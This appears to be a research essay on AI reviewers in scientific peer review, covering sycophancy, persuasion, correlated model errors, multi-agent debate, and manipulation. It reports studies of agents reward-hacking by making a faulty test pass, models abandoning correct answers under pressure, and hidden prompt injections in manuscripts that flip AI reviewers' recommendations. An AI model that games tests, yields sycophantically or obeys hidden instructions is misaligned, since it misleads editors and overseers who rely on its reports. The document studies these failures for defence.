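In an AI debate, a judge hears two sides and picks one. When an author disputes an AI reviewer's objection, the author is one of the sides, and often there is no judge. To correct errors, such an exchange should bring the author nearer the truth, and the AI system should change its position only when given a good reason.

### Do people end up nearer the truth?

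Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. Psychologists have often assumed that a short conversation cannot do this. Each of the 2,190 believers in the study described a theory and the evidence for it, and the model argued against that evidence. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

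In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what caused the effect. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original procedure | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
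| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse, although the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than six or seven points. In a second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. The believers seem to have responded mainly to evidence, as an author should.

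People who respond to evidence may also respond to false evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than those against them. The ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results.

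When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points in arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points in arguing for one. Accurate arguments could raise belief because true facts can mislead when someone selects them and leaves out the context. Newer models responded differently when told to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, while GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

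AI systems can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive, but they were less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to supply facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% of them were accurate.

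The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, and neither did a larger share of false claims when the total number of claims was the same. Many of the political questions had no right answer, so the study can't show whether people ended up nearer the truth. But the average conversation lasted nine minutes, which is too short for anyone to check 25 claims.

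In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were better than human experts at persuading people. The trial in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) came closer to a scientific question, because GPT-4.1 tried to persuade Americans to accept the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. None of the participants in either study was defending their own research.

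A specialist might be harder to persuade, because an AI system would have fewer new facts to offer. The conspiracy trials provide some evidence against this, since people who had already heard many counterarguments changed their views about as much as the rest. But that result may not apply to specialists, because believing that the moon landing was faked is very different from having spent ten years on a research question.

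### When an AI system gives way

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" led ten models to change an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks. It also cites researchers who traced such changes to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones.

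A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model goes from right to wrong, from progressive sycophancy, in which it goes from wrong to right. Whether yielding makes a model more accurate overall depends on how often each happens and on how many answers were right at first.

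In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) worked out when changing answers to yes-or-no questions makes a model more accurate. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, h the share of those right answers that the model abandons, and b the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy then changes by (1 − a)b − ah, which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). For a model that starts at 90%, b must be more than nine times h. If such a model answers 100 questions, abandons 10% of its 90 right answers and corrects half of its 10 wrong ones, it loses nine right answers and gains five. Its accuracy falls to 86%, even though it changed wrong answers at five times the rate at which it changed right ones.

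Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with a passage meant to settle it. Another "assistant" then gave the opposite answer without a reason. When the prompt described this assistant as a specialist, all five models became less accurate, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini gave up 16.9% of its right answers when the specialist disagreed and 10.0% when an anonymous assistant did. In a smaller test that included four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 passed its break-even point.

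The same models also kept most of their wrong answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed 10.2% of its right answers when the specialist disagreed, but kept roughly 70% or more of its wrong ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash corrected none of its mistakes when the disagreement was anonymous.

In this test the assistant disagreed with every answer, right or wrong, so its disagreement was no evidence that an answer was wrong. But an author who disputes an objection usually has some reason to, so a critic could sensibly become a little less confident. The models' mistake was to change right answers that the passage in front of them still supported.

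Some of the newest models are better at resisting a person's mistaken objections. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student shows a model a correct solution to an engineering problem about the forces in a truss and insists that the solution is wrong. GPT-6 Astra still called the solution correct in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. The proprietary models rejected the student's correct solution 12.4% of the time on problems they had solved themselves. The rate was lowest for Gemini 4 Argon, at 1.6%, and highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model from the same company, at 25.5%.

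The form of the pressure matters too. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models, plainly stating the wrong answer had more effect than appealing to authority or expressing strong conviction. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tried several ways of supporting a wrong answer to a probability problem. A justification that another model had written when it made the same mistake was by far the most damaging, and models that were good at the problems resisted it only slightly better than the others. Authors who ask a language model to write their reply to an AI reviewer would be supplying this kind of argument.

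Suppose an AI reviewer makes 100 objections, of which 80 are valid, and the authors dispute them all. If the reviewer withdraws 15% of the valid objections and 30% of the wrong ones, it withdraws 12 valid and 6 wrong. Two-thirds of the withdrawn objections were therefore valid, so an editor who took a withdrawal to mean that the paper was sound on that point would usually be mistaken. The authors would also still face 14 wrong objections. A reviewer that never withdrew an objection would keep all 80 valid ones, but the authors could not correct its mistakes.

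### Verifying an answer by questioning the model

An author or editor who can't rely on a model's confidence or concessions can still check what it says. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses how much checking is enough. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the replies. In the paper, the language model is the prover and the person is the verifier.

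In one example, a conference organizer asks a model for a schedule without conflicts. The organizer lists all the requirements, picks one at random, and asks the model for the relevant entries. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organizer rejects the schedule. Each passed check raises a running score. The organizer accepts the schedule once the score reaches a level fixed in advance, and rejects it if time runs out first.

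The score works like the gambler's money in POPPER, the automated system for testing hypotheses. It starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q, where q is the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. A false claim then has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however cleverly the model answers. This guarantee requires several conditions:

1. The claim is definitely true or false, and nobody changes it during the review.
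2. Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies.
3. The person carries out each check correctly with a known minimum probability.

A true claim has a good chance of being accepted only if the model usually supplies what the person needs to check it and the person has time for enough checks.

The person doesn't need access to the model's internal workings, because they can check whether its explanation is correct even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Only passed checks raise the score, so persuading the person doesn't help the model. Clarifying questions can help the person decide where to look, but they don't count as evidence.

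Checking requirements at random works poorly when the list is long. If a schedule fails one of 100 requirements and the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule passes each random check with probability 0.991, and the score reaches 20 only after 332 passes. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the failed requirement about 1% of the time, if the organizer's errors are independent.

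The method does better when a small check can expose an error anywhere. Multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers) is laborious, but a shortcut using random numbers exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In a worked example, a person who redoes the whole multiplication could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time because of slips. Five shortcut checks lower this limit to 3.3%, which meets the 5% target, and a correct product still has at least a 91% chance of acceptance. But the rates of human error are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested the method on people. If redoing the multiplication were half as taxing as assumed, it would also meet the target.

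Simulations with a model as the verifier suggest that questioning alone is unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 without prescribed checks. When Sonnet was told to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 6% of those answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model. On a harder set of questions, which Sonnet answered honestly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones.

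An author can use an agreed check to settle an objection that a table is inconsistent or that the code does something different from what the paper describes, but no such check would settle an objection that the conclusions are overstated.

### Can an AI system be an epistemic peer?

When a person can't check what an AI system claims, they have to decide how much weight to give its opinion on its own. Conciliatory philosophers hold that people should move their views a long way towards those of an epistemic peer who disagrees with them. To count as a peer, the system would need evidence and competence about equal to the person's, and philosophers usually also assume that a peer sincerely believes what it says.

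An AI reviewer and an author seldom have the same evidence. The model has learnt from far more text than anyone could read, while the author knows what happened in the laboratory. If they disagree for that reason, each should share the evidence the other lacks before either changes their confidence. When Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias, the paper's authors needed only to point to the equation that corrected it. Experimenters can give a model and a person the same documents, but the model still draws on what it learnt in training, which it may be unable to trace to a source.

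An AI system's competence is in some ways easier to establish than a scientist's, because researchers can test a model on a thousand questions with known answers. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" of medical diagnosis, which averages the doctor's probabilities with the algorithm's. Averaging is reasonable if their records are about equal. If the algorithm's record is better, some philosophers think its verdict should replace the doctor's own reasons altogether. Their argument, which Lange (2025) sets out in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is that mixing your own reasons with the verdict of a more reliable authority will make you less accurate.

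Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a scientist 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the system is right 69% of the time (0.18/0.26). A scientist who had to answer at once should side with the system, but one who has time has good reason to look again, because there is a 31% chance that the system is wrong.

Lange himself thinks that users should add a reliable system's output to their own reasons. He would have them defer to the system by default, except in four situations: the question lies outside the area where others have validated the system, the system has shown bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. In research, at least one of these will often apply, because the system has no record on new findings and its average record can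 hide a weakness. Scientists who assessed AI reviewers for Kim and colleagues found that the reviewers were right more than 80% of the time but repeatedly misjudged what was normal in a field.

Philosophers disagree more sharply about sincere belief. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models complete patterns in text and form no beliefs about the world, so they are not epistemic agents. They warn that plausible language makes people feel they know something without having done the work of judging it. Lange attributes to Alvin Goldman the view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements, which would rule out a system without beliefs. But Lange finds it compelling that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and counts this as a reason to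 reject accounts that require belief.

The case of a calculator supports Lange's side, because a calculator has no beliefs, yet a friend who gets $45 when it shows $42.96 should give way. But a calculator shows the same total whatever its owner hopes to see. Sincerity gives similar protection with a human peer, because someone who says what they believe isn't simply saying what they were told to argue or what the listener wants to hear. A language model's answers often do change with its instructions or its listener. The same model argued for and against the same kind of conspiracy theory on instruction, and GPT-4o-mini gave up right answers because a stranger claimed to be a specialist. A researcher can test for this without deciding whether models have beliefs, by asking the model the same question in several separate conversations that suggest different answers. If its answer changes with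 the suggestion, it deserves little weight.

*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports another objection, that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning to a doctor and so can never be an equal "sparring partner". This is persuasive for a program that only labels images, but weaker for a language model that can point to a line of code or supply a counterexample. The person can judge that reason on its merits, even if it isn't how the model reached its answer.

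Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, propose that a doctor should consult another doctor if an AI system disputes the diagnosis, and can go ahead if it agrees. An editor could likewise ask a human specialist when an author and an AI reviewer disagree. Kempt and Nagel worry that doctors will look at the system's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. Conversely, a sycophantic language model that has seen the doctor's diagnosis may simply agree with it. Agreement is much better evidence for a diagnosis if the doctor and the system each answer before seeing the other's answer.

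## Whether the critics make different mistakes

A doctor and an AI system that answer separately can't copy each other, but they can still make the same mistake, as Blondlot and the physicists who confirmed his N-rays did. When critics tend to make mistakes on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and a journal gains less by adding another reviewer.

### What another critic adds

If each of n critics catches an error with probability p, and their misses are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

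Reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment caught about 30% of major errors. Four such reviewers would together catch 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if they missed errors independently, but only 30% if they all missed the same ones.

Critics who have nothing in common can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose each critic catches 60% of the easy errors, which make up half the total, and nobody catches the rest. Each critic catches 30% of all errors, but four together catch only 49%.

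Adding critics also adds false alarms. If each of the four wrongly objects to 10% of sound papers, independently of the others, 34% of sound papers will receive at least one wrong objection. An editor could reduce the effect of these false alarms by acting only when most of the critics agree.

The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) explains why such a vote can work. If each voter is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and their votes are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as more voters join. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can weaken or even reverse this advantage. For three voters who are each right with probability p, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives the majority's accuracy as 3p² − 2p³ if they are independent and p if they always vote alike. If p is 80%, the majority is right about 90% of the time in the first case and 80%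 in the second.

When the task is to find errors, a vote discards any error that only one critic noticed. If an editor can check an objection, checking it is better than counting how many critics made it.

### How much AI reviewers repeat one another

Kim and colleagues studied reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and estimated how many pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 21% did when both reviewers were AI systems, compared with about 3% when both were human.

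That comparison exaggerates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter. They averaged about four points, and two identical four-point reviews would match in only 4 of 16 pairs of points, or 25%. The human reviews averaged about nine points, which lowers that figure to 11%. After a rough adjustment for length, the AI reviewers repeated one another about three times as often as the human reviewers did.

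About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists who rated these points judged 82% of them correct, though they were somewhat less likely to be important. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made, about the same as a second human reviewer (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, but would have raised about 61% if they had been independent.

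Review scores show the same pattern. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. AI reviewers evidently share some standards that human reviewers don't. If those standards are mistaken, averaging more AI scores won't remove the mistake.

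Reviews at real conferences are becoming more alike too. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the separate problems each review raised, then divided the number of problems two reviews shared by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, this overlap averaged 12.0% in reviews for the 2026 meeting and 21.3% in reviews for 2027. Variety fell less than those figures suggest, since three reviews of a paper together raised 19.0 different problems, down from 19.9.

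Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. But the detector also flags many human reviews that a model has only polished. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and written the reviews themselves. The trend could also reinforce itself, since *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training a model on AI-written reviews made its ratings and comments more uniform.

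### Shared mistakes across models

Two reviewers may make the same criticism because it is right, so overlap alone doesn't prove that they share errors. Testing for shared errors requires questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed 33% too. It is more worrying that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

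AI models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

These similarities can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer. No method of choosing between models can help when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that this almost never happened on multiple-choice questions but did happen on mathematics and code tasks that were open-ended, as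 reviewing a paper is.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine models was worth. The models, from seven developers, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A panel of k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

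All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, so their agreement is useful evidence, but far weaker than the agreement of nine independent models, which would make an answer nearly certain.

The right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same models were worth only 2.0 votes on another task with fixed answers. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth four to six votes, but that comparison favours people because a human majority set the answers.

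### Discussing a question until the models agree

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues had several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The team reported that this improved the models' factual accuracy and reasoning, according to *Minority Sentinel* (2026). Researchers call the method multi-agent debate, though it has no judge and no model has to defend a side. The group's answer is usually the one most of the models give at the end.

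A group of models can also vote without talking to each other. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debate on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model each time. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One copy alone | Five vote at once | Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | Five rounds, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
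| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting immediately was more accurate than voting after discussion, and longer discussion was less accurate than shorter discussion. Qwen's results depend heavily on one arithmetic test, in which discussion changed many correct answers to wrong ones. On the other six test sets, an immediate vote and a vote after two rounds of discussion were both right about 73% of the time.

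Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of how agents influence one another. For example, an agent might have ten marbles, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and answer by drawing one at random. It then hears from a colleague with the same mixture and adds a marble for the colleague's answer. Its share of right marbles rises to 7/11 with probability 0.6 and falls to 6/11 with probability 0.4. The average is 6.6/11, or 60%, the same as at the start. Discussion can move the group towards agreement without, on average, bringing it closer to the truth.

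The agents in this model count answers and ignore reasons. Real discussion can do better if good arguments carry more weight than bad ones, as they seem to have done when groups of students solved Wason's card puzzle. Choi and colleagues improved the results by changing the procedure so that correct answers had more influence.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the answers that agents change because of other agents from those they change on reconsidering alone. They gave five GPT-4o agents questions on which the agents disagreed. When each agent reconsidered on its own, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer once the agent saw the others' answers without their reasons. Some of these switches corrected a mistake and others introduced one.

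Reading the others' full reasoning made individual agents more accurate. But the majority answer was no better than when each agent reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more text. An editor who consults several AI reviewers should therefore collect their verdicts before showing them each other's reasoning. The early disagreements are worth keeping, since a group that agrees too soon may stop investigating, as Zollman's simulated doctors did.

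### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that see one another's work can also copy misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on one OpenAI model. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by adding a line that returned the wrong answer.

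Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' programs that showed which ones the system had accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. Rejecting a cheat still left a working method where other agents could copy it. Cheating also passed between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six others. 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

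Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Also, every task was a programming problem with a test that no program could pass without cheating, so the temptation was stronger than in most research. Still, if agents reanalyse a dataset and each can see which of the others' analyses were approved, ten matching results may all derive from the first.

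### Different models

The easiest way to try to find critics that make different mistakes is to use models from different companies. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7%. Reviewers with the same individual detection rates, but whose misses were independent, would have caught 64%.

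Part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 52% of the errors and the mixed pair caught 57%, which is not a significant difference. The 56.7% was also the best result for any mixed pair of runs, and the worst was 44.7%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a change of company can achieve so little. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a given false claim is:

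p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two critics each accept 20% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving ρ at 0.36 and instead reducing both error rates to 15% lowers that share to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

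Other results are mixed. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no detectable advantage in combining model families. *X-Coder* (2026) found a modest one. Taking two solutions from each of two models gave accuracy 2.64 percentage points higher than taking four from one model. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a second checker helped most when one model was reluctant to reach a verdict and the other was decisive, whatever their families, though the finding is based on only six arrangements. Rather than choosing AI reviewers by company, an editor would do better to test pairs on papers with planted errors and keep the pair that together misses the fewest.

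### Different evidence and assigned dissent

Critics could also differ in what they examine. Rewording the question is not enough. Kohli's nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes whichever prompt they received, and slightly fewer when told to reason step by step. Song withheld the original requirements from some reviewers, so they had to judge the work on its own merits. Without the requirements, the two weaker models did slightly better and the strongest did not, but Song did not test whether these differences were due to chance.

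*ScholarPeer* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from an AI reviewer that searches the literature and can follow different leads each time it runs. On a measure of how varied a paper's reviews are, the system scored 0.31, compared with 0.43 for human committees and at most 0.25 for other AI systems. But more varied reviews don't necessarily catch more errors. To test this directly, researchers could give one critic the manuscript, another the code and data, and a third the cited papers, then compare their detection rate with that of three critics who each had everything.

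An editor might instead tell one critic to disagree. Vaid's experiments come closest to testing this, because in some of them an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the system had not yet ruled on the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

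The agents who gave these warnings were right, and they pointed to something their teammates could check. A critic told to object regardless of the evidence will often be wrong, and Tang and Lin found that models abandon many correct answers when another assistant merely contradicts them. Assigned dissent is therefore most promising when the dissenter speaks before the group decides and has to give a counterexample or point to a faulty line.

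### Panels of people and AI systems

The evidence for combining people with AI systems is better. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about 5% of the pairs of criticisms matched when one reviewer was human and the other an AI system, which is not clearly more than the 3% for two humans. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI system would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only slightly, and adding an AI system to the three would probably increase it. But the three AI reviewers missed more than half of the specific points that people had raised, so replacing all three humans would lose many of those points.

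This advantage depends on people forming their own objections. If two of three human reviewers ask the same model what is wrong with a paper and submit its answer, their reports may raise the same objections. The rising overlap at ICLR suggests this is already happening to some extent. Editors could protect reviewers' independence by asking them to submit their criticisms before they see any AI review, but would have to trust them not to consult a model privately.

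## Incentives, manipulation and who answers for a criticism

Editors depend on reviewers to be honest as well as competent. A reviewer who has promised to work alone can still consult a model, and one who notices a flaw can keep quiet about it to help a friend. Human reviewers have some reasons to resist these temptations, but AI reviewers lack most of them. Some authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers.

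### What keeps human critics honest

A scientist who publishes a false accusation of error loses standing with colleagues who may later judge their job applications. Rivalry also helps, because a rival has a motive to look for errors and the accused author has a motive to expose the rival's mistakes. Peer reviewers are usually anonymous to authors, but the editor knows who they are and can stop inviting those whose objections are repeatedly wrong.

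The pressures on reviewers are often weak. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues point out in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that journals seldom pay reviewers, and that only 5.6% of reviewers signed their reports at one ecology journal that gave them the choice. If an error is found years later, readers can see who wrote the paper but not who reviewed it. Anonymity lets junior researchers criticize powerful ones, but it also protects a reviewer who delays a competitor's paper or demands citations to their own work. Editors can't easily drop such reviewers, because reviewers are scarce. At five Elsevier journals, the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017.

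An editor's oversight fails if the reviewer is an impostor. In 2012 the South Korean plant scientist Hyung-In Moon admitted to having reviewed his own papers. He had recommended reviewers to journals and supplied email addresses that led back to him or his colleagues. An editor became suspicious because the favourable reports arrived within 24 hours, and journals eventually retracted 28 papers. Editors can also be at fault. In September 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a digest from a site that tracks retractions, reported that an Elsevier journal had retracted more than 100 papers, partly because of editors' conflicts of interest.

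Even after critics expose a fraud, journals can take years to correct the record. In 2009 readers noticed that the data in a paper by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt looked too regular, and the journal retracted it the next year. In 2011 a group of editors announced nearly 90 more retractions because his studies lacked proper ethical approval. More than 200 of his papers have now been retracted. His results had also affected the evidence on starch solutions, which hospitals gave to critically ill patients. In 2013 Ryan Zarychanski and colleagues pooled the trials and found a 7% higher risk of death among patients given starch, on the edge of statistical significance. When they left out seven of Boldt's trials, the increase was 9% and clearly significant.

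Retraction Watch's database held more than 59,000 retractions in May 2025 and more than 65,000 in July 2026. The rise could reflect more misconduct, better policing or both. Investigations are slow. 박 (2026), in *김선민 의원 "연구재단 관리 연구부정 예비조사 3년…이유 뭔가"*, reports that one South Korean inquiry overseen by the National Research Foundation took 911 days and another was still open after 1,037. Volunteers do much of the detective work, though they gain little from it and may make enemies.

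Some conferences have increased the penalties reviewers can face. For 2026, ICML, a large machine learning conference, required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and warned that it might reject all papers submitted by reviewers who failed in their duties. If other conferences or journals ask, ICML may also give them the names of people who break its ethics rules.

### What shapes an AI reviewer's judgement

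An AI reviewer has no career to advance and no friends among the authors, so it lacks the usual reasons to write a dishonest report. It also lacks the fear of embarrassment that makes a human reviewer check an objection twice. Its reports depend on its training and instructions. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but is unlikely to hear about a false objection to a single manuscript.

Training can make a model too generous a reviewer. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all of them, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. Verma found that the models favoured values such as benevolence and tolerance, which suit a helpful assistant better than a referee. The instructions did not give a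 target acceptance rate, so a better prompt might have helped. A lenient reviewer can still report errors, so editors have good reason to read the criticisms and ignore the verdict.

### Hidden instructions

A language model reads a manuscript and its user's instructions as text, and can confuse the two. Authors can exploit this by hiding instructions in the manuscript from human readers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) discusses 18 arXiv manuscripts that contained such instructions. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the practice as a test of whether reviewers were breaking rules against using AI. This defence is weak when the hidden instruction is to praise the paper, because an instruction to include a harmless but distinctive phrase in the review would expose a rule-breaker just as well.

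The practice has since reached published papers. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes a preprint in which Nick Brown, co-inventor of the GRIM test, found a hidden instruction by searching the file for a single word. The journal version of that paper did not contain the instruction, but a biomechanics journal published another paper with its hidden instruction intact. The second paper's authors confirmed adding it while revising the manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, as Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports. Lin cautions that finding such text doesn't show how often it has changed a review.

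Hidden text in a manuscript can change an AI reviewer's recommendation. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models four versions of a urology manuscript, one without planted flaws and three with them. Under ordinary instructions, none of the models recommended acceptance. When the researchers added one hidden sentence of praise, the models recommended acceptance nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers also told the models to be strict, two still accepted everything, and the third asked for minor revisions but raised its scores.

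The hidden sentence also weakened the criticism, cutting the share of reviews that found every planted flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%. In an earlier version of the study, the team also told the models to reject the paper. The hidden text then no longer raised the scores significantly, but the models still found fewer flaws. An editor who ignores an AI reviewer's verdict is therefore only partly protected from hidden text. The study used a single manuscript and inexpensive models that were already old when the study appeared.

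Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 180 real papers in cardiology and critical care, reported in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection during simulated medical peer review*. They recorded each model's recommendation, then hid text in the manuscript asking for the opposite. They also repeated the test with a prompt telling the model to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it.

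| Model | Recommendation changed, no warning | Recommendation changed, with warning | Hidden text noticed, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
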